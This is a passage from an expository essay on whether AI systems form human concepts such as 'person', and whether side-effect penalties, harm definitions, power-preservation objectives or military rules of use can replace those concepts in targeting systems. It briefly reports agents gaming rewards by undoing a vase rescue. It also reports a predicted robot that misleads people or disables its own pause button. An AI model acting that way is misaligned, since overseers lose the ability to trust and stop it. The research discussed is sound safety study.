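The theorem describes ideal reasoners, and the matching evidence from real systems comes mostly from comparisons between neural networks. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even when they differ in design, training data or type of input. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", though it finds no consensus on what the networks converge to.

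How similar two networks appear depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity. In one method, they give both networks the same items and compare each item's nearest neighbours. If seven of the ten nearest neighbours of a picture of a clinic are the same in both networks, the networks score 0.7 on that picture. Other methods, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the pattern of similarities among all the items.

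Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, questioned whether raw similarity scores are reliable. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises their finding that model size and the way researchers combine scores across layers can both inflate similarity. Comparing every layer of one network with every layer of another and keeping the best match gives deeper networks higher scores by chance. Gröger and colleagues estimated the effect of chance by shuffling the data and corrected for it. The upward trend in CKA and similar measures then largely disappeared, while the trend in shared neighbours remained. Larger networks were more alike in which items they placed close together, but not in how far apart they placed them.

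Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction itself can remove a trend when researchers apply it to the best match over many layers. They conclude that global convergence "remains open". Both sides still accept that networks agree about neighbours. The experiments by Wynn and colleagues suggest that a lesson about one item carries over to its neighbours, so two networks that agree about neighbours should extend a penalty to new cases in similar ways. But the agreement scores are averages over many items, so networks with a high score can still disagree about unusual cases, such as a school that soldiers have occupied.

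*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a more sceptical study, compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It reports an average CKA similarity score of 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones. On its interpretation, training makes models less similar, and the similarity that remains comes from shared design and shared data statistics. The comparison uses the kind of raw score that Gröger and colleagues found unreliable, so it is weak evidence about how much models converge. But it does show that a high CKA score need not reflect anything the models have learned about the world.

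The same paper finds that convergence is strongest in the layers that process the input, before the model produces an answer. It compares this to mammals, whose early visual systems contain similar edge detectors even though planning and decision-making differ greatly between species. If the pattern holds for targeting systems, two systems could recognise people in much the same way but treat those people very differently.

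*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) proposes a modest reading of the hypothesis, in which networks may converge on a shared statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations. This reading fits the theorem, which also starts from agreement about observations. It also means that the forecast depends on the data, because networks whose data contain no trace of people have no basis for converging on the concept of a person.

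### Concepts in models trained on text

Nearly every page of text written by people depends on what someone wanted, did or suffered. Learning the concepts of wanting, acting and suffering therefore helps a model predict the next word, even if nobody rewards it for caring about them. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) gave language models a task that required inferring concepts from context. The models' internal representations converged on a common structure that did not depend on the context. This structure predicted human judgements and corresponded closely to patterns of activity in the human brain. The study concludes that models can learn critical aspects of human concepts from text prediction alone, without direct experience of the world.

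Models match people more closely on some types of concept than on others. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared people with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two early OpenAI models, on 4,442 words. Both models agreed closely with people on dimensions such as emotion, but much less on those involving the senses and bodily movement. GPT-4 came closer than GPT-3.5, and the researchers link its gains to additional training on images. These models are now several generations old, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current systems. The link with images is still relevant to a machine that has to connect the word "person" with shapes on a thermal camera.

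More direct evidence comes from work that changes a model's internal representations and observes the effect. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) studies Anthropic's Claude models with a technique called the Jacobian lens. A language model passes its input through many layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called an activation. The technique estimates how a small change in an activation would alter the model's chances of producing each word in its vocabulary, immediately or later in the text, and averages the estimates over a thousand prompts. This gives a direction in the activations for each word. The directions that are strongly present show which words the model is disposed to say, including many it never says.

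In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The word "soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the model gave that answer. When they replaced the soccer component of the activation with an equal amount of the rugby component, the model answered "rugby". The experiment covered fourteen categories, such as countries and animals.

A further experiment tested whether these directions have a special role by splitting the model's representation of each concept into the part that a few lens words could account for and the remainder. The lens part contained only 6–7% of the variance in a typical concept. Yet swapping it put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for a change of equal size to the remainder. The lens therefore identifies categories that the model uses when it reports what it has in mind.

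Some of these categories concern human feelings. In nine prompts, a user mentioned a recent death while asking about something practical, such as how to preserve a relative's letters. As the model replied, words such as "grief" and "sympathy" ranked highest in the lens's output. This happened in both the finished model and the base model, which had learned only to predict text. Nine prompts are very few, but the result is what one would expect if prediction produces such concepts and later training mainly changes how the model uses them.

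The lens cannot show how many of a model's concepts are familiar, because it can only name concepts that have a single entry in the vocabulary. A concept without a human name will show up as loosely related words or not at all. Gurnee and colleagues report that some lens readings make no sense to them, and they do not know whether these are noise, unnamed concepts or content they fail to recognise. Carlsmith, in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, warns of "serious selection effects" in interpretability research generally. Researchers who look for concepts they can understand will mostly find those, whatever else the model contains.

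### What AlphaZero learned by itself

AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without human games or advice. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research that found human-like chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. The program and human players had evidently picked out some of the same structure in the game. This is probably better evidence for convergence between human and machine concepts than any study of language models, because AlphaZero could not have learned the concepts from human text.

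Schut and colleagues then searched for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations and looked for the simplest directions that could explain its plans. They discarded any direction whose information was also present in human games. They tried to teach each remaining concept to another AI program that did not already know it, and kept the concept only if the lesson improved that program's play. Finally, they turned these concepts into puzzles for four of the world's best grandmasters.

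In one puzzle, most players would press the attack on the king's side by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board, which the researchers say is the only plan that keeps its advantage. After studying AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, the grandmasters chose its moves more often than before. The researchers conclude that the program's knowledge goes beyond what people know but is "not beyond human grasp".

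The study tested only four players, and some of their improvement may have come from practice. The selection procedure also favours the optimistic conclusion, because the researchers discarded concepts they could not teach, which were the ones most likely to be beyond human understanding. The study therefore cannot show how common such concepts are. It does show that a system can share many concepts with people and also have useful ones that people had not formed, even in a game that experts have studied for centuries.

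AlphaZero has no concept of a person. A chess position contains no information about whether an opponent has a family, and knowing about the family would not help to predict the next position. More computing power would have made AlphaZero better at chess without changing this. A claim about "any capable learner in our world" therefore has to mean a learner whose observations come from our world, not just one physically located in it.

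### Concepts as tools for a goal

Even when people appear in the data, a system may not group what it sees the way people would. Kaj Sotala's *Concept Safety* (2019) describes concepts as tools for achieving values. Sotala's *What are concepts for, and how to deal with alien concepts* (2015) develops this idea through reinforcement learning, arguing that a learner benefits from grouping situations that call for similar actions and lead to similar rewards, and gains nothing from a distinction that never affects its reward.

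Sotala's example is an agent that DeepMind trained to play Atari video games. A map of its internal representations for *Space Invaders* placed game states close together if their expected future scores were similar, even when they looked different on the screen. States that looked alike but had different expected scores were further apart. A targeting system that earns points for destroying trucks might represent a truck full of soldiers and a truck full of fleeing civilians in the same way, because destroying either earns the same points. If it were penalised for killing civilians, it would score better by distinguishing between them.

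A definition by Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, makes the point more precise. A model compresses its input X into a smaller set of variables C in order to work out an answer Y. The compression counts as lossless if

I(Y; C) ≈ I(Y; X),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The model may throw away anything in X that does not help with Y. If Y is the military value of a truck, it can throw away the passengers and still be lossless by this definition.

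The strength of this argument depends on how broad the system's task is. Sotala grants that people do not form concepts only because they are useful. People find novelty rewarding in itself, although other rewards help direct their curiosity, and they seem to build models of their surroundings automatically, without feedback. Many AI systems likewise learn to predict large amounts of varied data before anyone trains them on a score. Such a system may keep distinguishing soldiers from families because the distinction helps it predict which truck will stop at a checkpoint, even though both trucks are worth the same points. Two targeting systems with identical scores could therefore have very different concepts, depending on what they learned before that training.

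A system that begins as a language model will almost certainly have a concept of a person, although it may struggle to match that concept to what a thermal camera shows. Another system might train only in a simulated district that has trucks, roads and houses but no residents, and earn points for destroying trucks. It would have no data from which to form the concept. If the programmers added crowds that slowed the trucks down, it might form a category for whatever blocks a road. That category would include both refugees and sheep, so the system could use it to predict traffic but not to spare refugees.

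Sotala also considers what should happen when new concepts disrupt old values. Before aeroplanes, nobody needed to say how far up a landowner's property extended. Once people could fly over a field, they had to decide whether they needed the owner's permission, and they chose the answer that best served what they already valued. Sotala suggests that an AI could revise its concepts in a similar way, by choosing the revision that yields the most reward under its original model. This resembles the repair from the previous section, in which engineers define the score using a coarse model that doesn't change. It has the same limitation, because the system's existing values can guide how it revises its category of residents only if the original score gave weight to residents.

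Sotala is more hopeful in a related paper. According to the abstract published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the paper reviews evidence that the human brain forms concepts through a fairly small set of rules. An AI that used similar rules might learn fuzzy concepts such as well-being or rights, which nobody can define formally. Under this proposal, designers would build in the conditions under which humans acquire such concepts, which implies that the concepts may not come automatically with capability.

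### From having a concept to aiming at it

If a system does form the concept of a person, its designers still have to find it. Barbiero and colleagues treat a concept as a set of descriptions together with exactly the objects that fit them, and call a translation sound if it preserves this match. Translating "red" into the Latin "rubrum" is sound because both words apply to the same objects. Suppose engineers find an internal category that responds to everyone in their test footage and translate it as "person". If the category instead stands for warm, upright, moving shapes, the translation will fail on a child asleep under a blanket. The engineers can't test every case, because even an image of 100 black-or-white pixels has about 10³⁰ versions.

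Researchers have considered whether a procedure could find the right translation by itself, which they call automated ontology identification. The procedure would take a system that predicts well and a set of easy cases that people have labelled, and return a "reporter" that answers a plain question, such as whether a street is empty of people. In a strict version, the reporter must never answer yes when the truth is no, although it may err the other way, and it must correctly answer yes in at least one case beyond the easy ones.

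These requirements are stronger than they look. Because a yes from the procedure is never wrong, engineers could keep adding each new case that gets a yes to the labelled set and running the procedure again. A small set of easy labels might then settle a vast number of hard cases, including some where the answer depends on what people value. Nobody has proved this impossible, but it is hard to see where the information about values would come from.

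Suppose a surgical robot returns a dog as its own mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ would look healthy, but the dog would starve because it could not digest any food on Earth. A diamond reversed in the same way would be just as good as before. A procedure given only examples of ordinary dogs and diamonds would need information about what people want from each to tell the harmful reversal from the harmless one.

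One answer is that the reporter need not decide such cases. It could answer "ambiguous", and the system could use only plans that get a clear yes. A weapon could hold its fire unless a street was clearly empty, without anyone settling where the category of a person ends. This would make the translation easier, but the system would often refuse to act where the evidence was unclear. The reporter would also still have to recognise ambiguity, and the engineers who equated people with warm, upright shapes would not have known that the sleeping child was a doubtful case.

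A system that finds the concept may still have a goal that doesn't refer to it, which is the pointers problem again. Carlsmith acknowledges that an AI can know what "harmlessness" means without being motivated by it, but argues that having the concept early makes that motivation more likely. Natural selection could not make humans care directly about spreading their genes, because for most of their history humans had no concept of genetic fitness. Language models acquire human concepts near the start of training, so later training can at least attach motives to them. The advantage is greatest for systems that learn from human text and then from human feedback. It is small for a targeting system with a fixed scoring formula, which may accurately count the residents in a street and still deduct points only for lit windows.

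## The view that limiting side effects can replace the concepts

If a robot carries a box across a room without breaking anything or moving anything else, it will probably hurt nobody, even if it cannot tell a person from a chair. Some researchers hope to generalise from cases like this. On their view, a system that changes little beyond what its task requires should harm few people, so its designers would not need to give it a concept of a person or a life.

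The appeal is practical, since nobody can list in advance everything a system ought to leave alone. Designers could instead use an impact penalty, which deducts points for change in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the score at each step as

r − β × d(s, s′).

Here r is the task reward, s is the actual state of the world, and s′ is the baseline state that the system compares with s. The function d measures how far s differs from s′, and β sets how much that difference counts.

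### What counts as no change

The obvious baseline is the system's starting state, but the world also changes by itself. Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld, a small simulated world of squares, in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Agents that tried to preserve the starting state took the sushi off the belt, because that state could not be restored once the customer had eaten it.

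Another candidate baseline is the world as it would now be if the system had never acted. In a second gridworld, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. Without the agent, the vase would have broken at the end of the belt, so an intact vase counted as a departure from the baseline. Many versions of the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

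The remedy is a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. This penalises each change only once, so the system gains nothing by undoing a rescue. To catch delayed effects, the method also compares the predicted future after acting with the predicted future after doing nothing.

Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge a remaining gap. If a car is on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash, so the system is not penalised for damage that the crash would have caused anyway. A missile in flight raises the same problem. If a family runs into the street after the launch, letting the missile land is the baseline and incurs no penalty.

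### Lost states and lost goals

A simple measure of change is how hard it would be to return to the baseline. But this reaches its maximum with the first irreversible act, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability, which averages the loss over all N states that the world could be in:

d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0).

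R(s, x) measures how easily the agent can get from state s to state x. It is 1 if the agent is already at x and 0 if it can never get there. In the discounted version, it falls as the number of steps required increases.

One test of relative reachability used a gridworld where a box blocked the way to a goal. The shortest route pushed the box permanently into a corner, while a slightly longer one left it movable. An agent with no penalty took the short route, as did an agent whose penalty measured only the difficulty of returning to the baseline. An agent penalized using relative reachability took the longer route, because a box in a corner makes many more states unreachable.

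Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure change by its effect on goals that the agent might have had. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its task. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could still expect on goal i after taking action a in state s. Then

penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|,

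and the agent's score is R − λ × penalty / scale. R is the task reward, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the scale is usually the sum of the Qᵢ if the agent does nothing. The auxiliary goals can be random. Breaking a factory's equipment would interfere with so many goals that it would probably interfere with whatever the designers really wanted. AUP charges for gains in ability as well as losses, since an agent that evades being switched off becomes better able to pursue almost anything.

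One of their gridworlds included a human who paced back and forth in front of the goal. An ordinary learning agent went straight to the goal and bumped into the human, which removed the human from the grid. The AUP agent reached the goal without bumping into the human, although its 30 auxiliary goals were random and nobody had told it that people matter. An agent that used relative reachability also avoided the human.

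This result gives some support to the view that systems can do without the concepts, but it depends on how the gridworld works. The state of the grid includes the human's position, so removing the human makes many states permanently unreachable. Removing any object that moved in the same way would have the same effect. The result shows that an agent can spare a person it represents only as a moving part of the scene, as long as its model includes that part and the agent's options depend on it.

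### SafeLife and a recent successor

Gridworlds like these have only dozens of states. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of cells live, die and spread. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the game, called avoiding side effects a large, unsolved problem. The agent earned points for creating or removing cells of certain colours. The researchers scored side effects by how much the agent disturbed green patterns, which were not part of its reward.

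A neural network produced the AUP agent's single auxiliary goal by compressing the agent's view into one number. The table compares this agent with one that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Remove cells | About 75% | About the same |
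| Create cells, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |

A cruder penalty, which penalised the agent for every cell that differed from its starting state, protected the green patterns better than AUP in the second and third of these tasks, but the agent earned less reward. When cells appeared at random, the agent with the cruder penalty wandered about and usually earned nothing. The AUP agent stopped moving altogether when the researchers made its penalty strong enough. They tested the agents in the environments they had trained them in, so the results do not show how AUP would perform in new ones.

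More recent work applies side-effect penalties to language models. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of the AUP penalty but replace the agent's own goals with scores from several overseers, such as smaller models or safety checks. The software strengthens the penalty after a bad outcome and relaxes it after a safe one, which holds the long-run rate of bad outcomes to a chosen target. Someone must still define a bad outcome, and if the definition includes injury to a person, the method relies on a human-centred concept even if the agent itself lacks it.

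### Stopping short of the best plan

Mild optimisation limits how far a system goes to maximise its score, on the assumption that the most harmful plans are often extreme ones. A quantiliser, for example, picks at random from a top-scoring fraction of its options. Suppose a system has 1,000 plans for slowing an enemy, and the highest-scoring one is to flood an inhabited valley. A system that always takes the highest-scoring plan will flood the valley, but a quantiliser that picks from the top 100 has only a 1 in 100 chance of doing so.

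Quantilisation gives little protection against ordinary harm. If 60 of the best 100 plans strike depots in inhabited streets, a quantiliser choosing at random among those 100 will pick such a plan 60% of the time. Krakovna and colleagues note that such methods help to prevent side effects but provide no way to measure them.

### What a death costs

The AUP penalty depends on changes in the agent's own abilities, and killing someone may not change these. In the earlier example, a drone can strike a depot worth 10 points, in a street with 12 residents, or a radar worth 7, in an empty field. The drone's auxiliary goals might be to photograph a bridge, patrol a road and return with ammunition left. If it holds fire, it can expect 10 points on each goal, or 30 in total. Firing a missile at either target lowers its expected score on the ammunition goal by 3, so the deduction is λ × 3/30, or 0.1λ,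 however many residents die.

The depot then scores 10 − 0.1λ and the radar 7 − 0.1λ, so the depot scores higher whatever the value of λ. Raising λ can make the outcome worse, because between 70 and 100 the penalty rules out the harmless strike on the radar but not the strike on the depot. Above 100, it rules out both.

Designers could add a goal that depends on the residents, such as delivering a letter to each of them. Their deaths would then reduce what the drone could achieve, so it would be penalised for them. But this would protect residents only as recipients of letters, and only if the drone's model included them, so a family sheltering in the street without an address would have no protection.

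Relative reachability can penalise a death directly, but only if the model distinguishes states in which a resident is alive from states in which the resident is dead. Suppose the model lists items that are each either intact or permanently destroyed, and the drone could destroy any of them separately. Destroying one item makes half of all states unreachable, and destroying two makes three-quarters unreachable. In general, destroying m items gives d = 1 − 1/2ᵐ. The table shows the scores when β is 8, rounded to whole points. In its last row, a strike on the radar would also break 12 panels of a fence.

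| What the model lists | Depot | Radar | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot and radar only | 6 | 3 | Depot |
| Also 1 resident of the depot's street | 4 | 3 | Depot |
| Also 12 residents of the depot's street | 2 | 3 | Radar |
| Also 12 residents and 12 fence panels | 2 | −1 | Depot |

In the last row the system kills 12 people to spare 12 fence panels, because the formula counts lost states and gives every state the same weight. The number of residents, whether 12 or 200, also makes little difference, since d cannot exceed 1.

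Under a penalty for putting states out of reach, a resident's death can count for more than a broken fence panel, but only because the resident could have been in more places. If a living resident can be in any of 99 places, their death puts 99% of states out of reach, compared with half for a panel. A goat that roamed as widely would count just as much, and a bedridden resident would count no more than a panel. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting each state, perhaps using human feedback to learn the weights. Designers could then put residents above fences and goats, but only by having the model recognise residents and by deciding how much their lives should count.

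### When the task is destruction

Designers who use impact penalties assume they can separate a task's intended effects from its side effects. Krakovna and colleagues compare an agent that could save time by walking into a vase with one that must break eggs to make an omelette. The penalty doesn't distinguish between breaking the vase and breaking the eggs. The first agent avoids the vase because breaking it would save only a little time, while the second breaks the eggs because the reward for an omelette exceeds the penalty.

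This separation is much harder in a military strike, because an action that harms residents can also bring a large gain in score. With one resident in the depot's street, β must exceed 12 for the system to choose the radar over the depot, but it must stay below 14 or the system will not strike the radar either. If the radar were worth only 5 points, no value of β would make the system choose it, because a penalty large enough to stop it from striking the depot would stop it from striking anything.

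Exempting the target from the penalty would help. The system would then incur no penalty for destroying the depot or the radar, and any β above 6 would spare the single resident without discouraging the strike on the radar. The exemption is easy to write for a depot. But if the intended effect is to kill soldiers, the exemption must cover the soldiers and not the residents. The system then needs a way to distinguish soldiers from civilians, a distinction the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

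### Protecting what other people can do

Supporters of the approach can reply that a system may still need less than the full human concept of a person. It might be enough to protect the options of others instead of the system's own. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, reward an agent for the prospects it leaves to others when it finishes:

score at the end = α₁ × r + γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s′).

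Here r is the agent's own reward, s′ is the state it leaves behind, and γ is the discount on later rewards. Each V is a possible value function, which gives the reward someone could expect from that state onwards, and P(V) is its probability. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ are the weights on the agent's own reward and on other people's expected reward. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that carries a tool around all day prevents others from using it, and a caring agent would weigh this against the effort of returning the tool.

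The agent does not need to know how many others there are, who they are or what actions they can take. In one version, the score falls if the agent makes others worse off but does not rise if it makes them better off. In another, the score depends only on the worst case.

Because the probabilities add up to 1, the basic formula takes an average, which deaths in a large population can barely change. Suppose a town has 1,200 people, each equally likely to be the one whose value function counts, and that V is 1 for someone who lives and 0 for someone who dies. The strike on the depot kills 12 people and lowers the average by 0.01. Ignoring the discount, α₂ would have to exceed 300 for this loss to outweigh the depot's lead of 3 points. If the formula instead added up each resident's prospects, the coefficient would only have to exceed 0.25 points per resident.

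Someone must still supply the value functions for this method, and the model must represent whatever those functions depend on, including whether people are alive. The method does not require a moral concept of a person, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues even extend their concern to processes such as waterways. But designers who wanted to treat soldiers differently from civilians would have to assign them separate coefficients, and the system would have to distinguish the two groups.

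Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, would have an AI system increase people's power to achieve whatever goals they might have. The system neither knows nor guesses their actual goals. For each person it computes

X = Σ V(g)²,

where V(g) is the probability that the person achieves possible goal g, given their habits, knowledge and limited rationality. Squaring favours reliable options over gambles. Someone who can choose freely among eight certain outcomes has an X of 8, or a power of log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

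The system's reward at each moment is essentially minus the sum of 1/X over all humans, apart from an exponent that discourages trading power now for power later. Someone with two options contributes −1/2, and someone with no choice contributes −1. Taking away a person's last choice between two options therefore lowers the reward by 1/2, and no gain for another person who already has two or more options can make up for that.

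Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a gridworld where a locked door stood between a human and the human's goal. The robot did not know the goal, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and move out of the way. Heitzig and Potham also use a form of mild optimisation, which makes the robot favour better actions without always taking the best one. This is a precaution in case the measure of power misses something important.

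The robot must know more than the phrase "any possible goal" suggests. Someone must tell it which parts of the world are humans, what each can do, what goals they could have, how rational they are and which habits and social norms they follow. Heitzig and Potham describe most of this as structural knowledge that does not depend on meaning, and hope it will be easier to obtain than knowledge of people's values. Yet a system watching a street through a thermal camera has to recognise people before it can calculate their power. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that identifying "who counts as human" could become a problem, as it could for any approach to alignment.

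Power also doesn't reliably show whether a person is alive. In a fully predictable world, the formula can give a dead person the same power, 0 bits, as a living person who can't influence anything. If engineers removed the dead from the list of humans, each death would delete a negative term and raise the robot's reward. The formula treats all humans alike, so a soldier's power counts as much as a resident's. That suits a system meant to value human lives in general, but not one meant to apply the law of war.

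Heitzig and Potham also predict some behaviour that few people would consider respectful. Their robot might mislead people about one another's behaviour if correct beliefs would make them less able to reach their goals, or disable its own pause button if it considered itself very useful to them.

The later paper *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a revised measure from a longer list of principles. Heitzig and Potham point out that AUP and relative reachability measure what an action rules out for the agent, not what humans can do. Their working hypothesis is that a system can be safe and useful even if it completely ignores people's actual goals. They argue for this from simple theoretical cases and leave larger tests to a companion paper.

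### Harm compared with what would have happened

Another possibility is to define harm and have the system avoid it. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) compares how a person fares with how they would have fared if the agent had taken a default action. In its simplest form,

harm = max(0, U(default) − U(action)),

where U is how well the person fares. If the default is to hold fire, and U is 1 for each resident who lives and 0 for each who dies, striking the depot does 12 units of harm and striking the radar does none.

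Comparing an action with a default makes it possible to distinguish harming someone from failing to benefit them. If Alice does not give Bob a set of golf clubs, most people would say that she failed to benefit him. Under a definition that compared her choice with every alternative, she would have harmed him, because she could have given him the clubs. Whoever chooses the default makes much of the moral judgement in doing so. If a weapon's default were to strike the most valuable target, killing the residents would not count as harm.

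In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) connect harm with what actually caused an outcome. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) sets out three conditions for an action to count as a cause. First, the action and the outcome must both have happened. Second, a different action would have led to a different outcome if some other facts were held as they actually were. Third, every part of the action must be necessary.

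*Counterfactual harm* objects that holding facts fixed in this way can blame the wrong person. In its example, an officer sees a soldier drowning and decides not to swim out to him. A gunman then shoots the soldier. If the officer had attempted the rescue, a different gunman would have shot the soldier. By holding fixed that this other gunman did not fire, the causal definition can count the officer's decision as a harm, even though the soldier would have died either way.

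The plain comparison has trouble with the opposite case. Suppose one drone destroys the depot, and another would have destroyed it a minute later if the first had held fire. The residents would have died anyway, so by this comparison the first drone did no harm. A fleet of identical drones could kill everyone in the street without any one of them counting as having done harm. The causal definition avoids this by holding fixed the fact that the other drone did not fire. *Counterfactual harm* also considers versions that follow only some of an action's effects. One of these could count the strike as harmful, but someone would have to choose which effects to follow.

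To use either definition, a system must know who might be affected and how each person would fare under each action. It also needs a causal model for working out what would have happened in other circumstances, and a default to compare outcomes with. It does not need to know why a life matters or who is a civilian. But somebody still has to decide how much worse death is than a broken arm, and the system will not count harm to a resident who is missing from its model.

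### Accepting some misalignment

All these methods require the system to calculate a proxy for harm to people. In *Acceptable Misalignment* (October 2026), van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues propose leaving more of that work to humans. They discuss robots that keep learning after release. They argue that full alignment with human values is impossible because people disagree about which values to choose and who should choose them, because values change, and because values may be too complex for engineers to encode fully. They therefore propose asking when the remaining risk of harm is acceptable, instead of trying to maximise alignment.

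Van Lier and colleagues set three conditions. The risk must be limited, which depends on how likely, severe and reversible the harm is, how many people it threatens and how vulnerable they are. It must be justified, which depends on who bears it, who has the power to accept it and who can obtain protection or redress. The assessment must also remain open to change. They compare this approach to playground design. Children will sometimes fall, but designers can limit the height of the equipment and soften the ground. They may also need to reassess equipment that was once safe, because it may start to burn children as summers grow hotter.

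Van Lier and colleagues model life with such robots on our relationship with animals. A dog does not share human values, but people can predict much of its behaviour from its body, its past and its surroundings, and can adapt their own behaviour to it. They would make robots predictable in a similar way. Developers would test what a robot can do and make sure its appearance does not mislead people about its abilities. Experts would then decide where it may work. It would start in organisations such as museums or hospitals, where several people could supervise what it learned, and would enter private homes only with limits on what it could learn there.

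The robot in this proposal can do without the concept of a person only if the humans around it have that concept, because they must recognise the harm, judge whether it is acceptable and intervene in time. The comparison with animals is also limited, because people have had thousands of years to learn how dogs behave, whereas a software update could change the behaviour of every robot of the same type overnight. Van Lier and colleagues have not tested their framework, and they leave open who would oversee its stages and whether it could apply to systems without a body, such as those built on language models.

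They do not discuss weapons, but their conditions would be hard for a targeting system to meet. They say a low probability does not make a catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable. The residents of the depot's street have no power to accept the risk, and those who die cannot obtain redress. The proposal also relies on trial and error to discover what a robot should do, which here would mean learning from residents' deaths.

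## The view that rules of use and human approval can replace the concepts

Armed forces already use many weapons that have no concept of a person, and rely on people to compensate. A sea mine cannot distinguish a warship from a ferry, but it endangers no ferries if the navy that laid it has closed the channel to civilian traffic. The military argument for limits generalises from such cases. On this view, a weapon need not recognise civilians if those who deploy it keep civilians out of its reach, or if someone who can recognise civilians approves each strike.

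When the AI system does not apply the concept of a civilian, a human has to, often long before the weapon fires. The table shows who applies it under six existing or proposed measures.

| Measure | Who applies the concept | When |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the type of target | Whoever writes the target profile | Before the weapon enters service |
| Limits on area, duration and situation | The commander | At activation |
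| No-strike list | Analysts who enter and update protected sites | Days to years before the strike |
| Collateral damage estimate | Planners | While planning the strike |
| "Ethical governor" | Programmers, and whoever supplies its maps | Before the mission |
| Human approval | The person who approves the strike | Seconds to days before impact |

The earlier someone applies the concept, the more can change before the strike.

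### Limits on what, where and for how long

Besides the ban on autonomous weapons that target people, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* recommends four limits on all the others. Targets should be objects that are military by nature. Users should restrict the area the weapon covers, how long it stays active and how much force it can use. They should use it only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. A human should supervise it, with time to intervene or switch it off.

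Nobody chooses the individual target once an autonomous weapon is active, so the ICRC argues that a commander must judge every possible strike in advance, for the whole area and period in which the weapon operates. It treats the attack as beginning at activation, although it acknowledges that views differ. If an attack began only when the weapon selected a target, the law would require a judgement at a moment when no human was making one. A commander can be confident that a warship will still be a military objective in an hour, because it is military by nature. But a truck becomes a military objective only through what people do with it, and one that carries soldiers now may carry a family by then.

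Limits on area and duration leave civilians less opportunity to arrive after the commander has checked. Suppose civilian vehicles enter a district at random, at an average of c per square kilometre per hour. If a weapon covers A square kilometres for T hours, the chance that at least one vehicle arrives is

1 − e^(−c × A × T).

If c is 0.01, a weapon that covers 10 square kilometres for an hour has about a 10% chance of encountering a civilian vehicle. Over a full day, the chance rises to 91%. If the commander restricts the weapon to one square kilometre for one hour, the chance falls to 1%, with no change to the weapon's sensors or its model of the world. But the formula assumes that vehicles arrive independently. Families fleeing a battle tend to leave at the same time by the same road, so a commander who relied on average traffic would underestimate the danger when it was greatest.

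The argument is strongest for the defence of ships against missiles. Many warships carry a close-in weapon system, typically a radar-guided gun that can fire automatically at incoming missiles. A missile that flies at 300 metres per second and first appears on radar 15 kilometres away arrives in 50 seconds, leaving little time for anyone to approve each shot, but the crew decide when to turn the system on and can cancel an engagement. The target profile can rely on speed, size and direction, because hardly anything civilian flies low and fast towards a warship. A concept of a person would add almost nothing, because nobody is aboard the missile and on the open sea there may be nobody else for kilometres.

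Even at sea, this depends on the crew being right that no civilian aircraft are nearby. In July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew had mistaken it for an attacking fighter and believed it was descending towards them, although the ship's system had recorded it climbing. The case counts against relying on limits, and also against relying on approval, since the officers who gave the order had the concept of a civilian.

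According to the ICRC, most current autonomous weapons are more like ship defences than a drone searching a town. Many are fixed in place, and a human supervises almost all of them in real time. But militaries are investing in swarms and in "offensive" systems such as loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target. The ICRC warns that this could erode the existing limits. It adds that an enemy can hack or deceive a weapon's sensors, so a system that was reliable in peacetime tests may be less reliable in war.

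The ICRC would also ban any autonomous weapon whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, including some that keep learning after activation. The other limits rely on this ban, because a commander who doesn't know what might trigger a weapon cannot judge its possible strikes in advance, however small the area.

### Lists, estimates and the ethical governor

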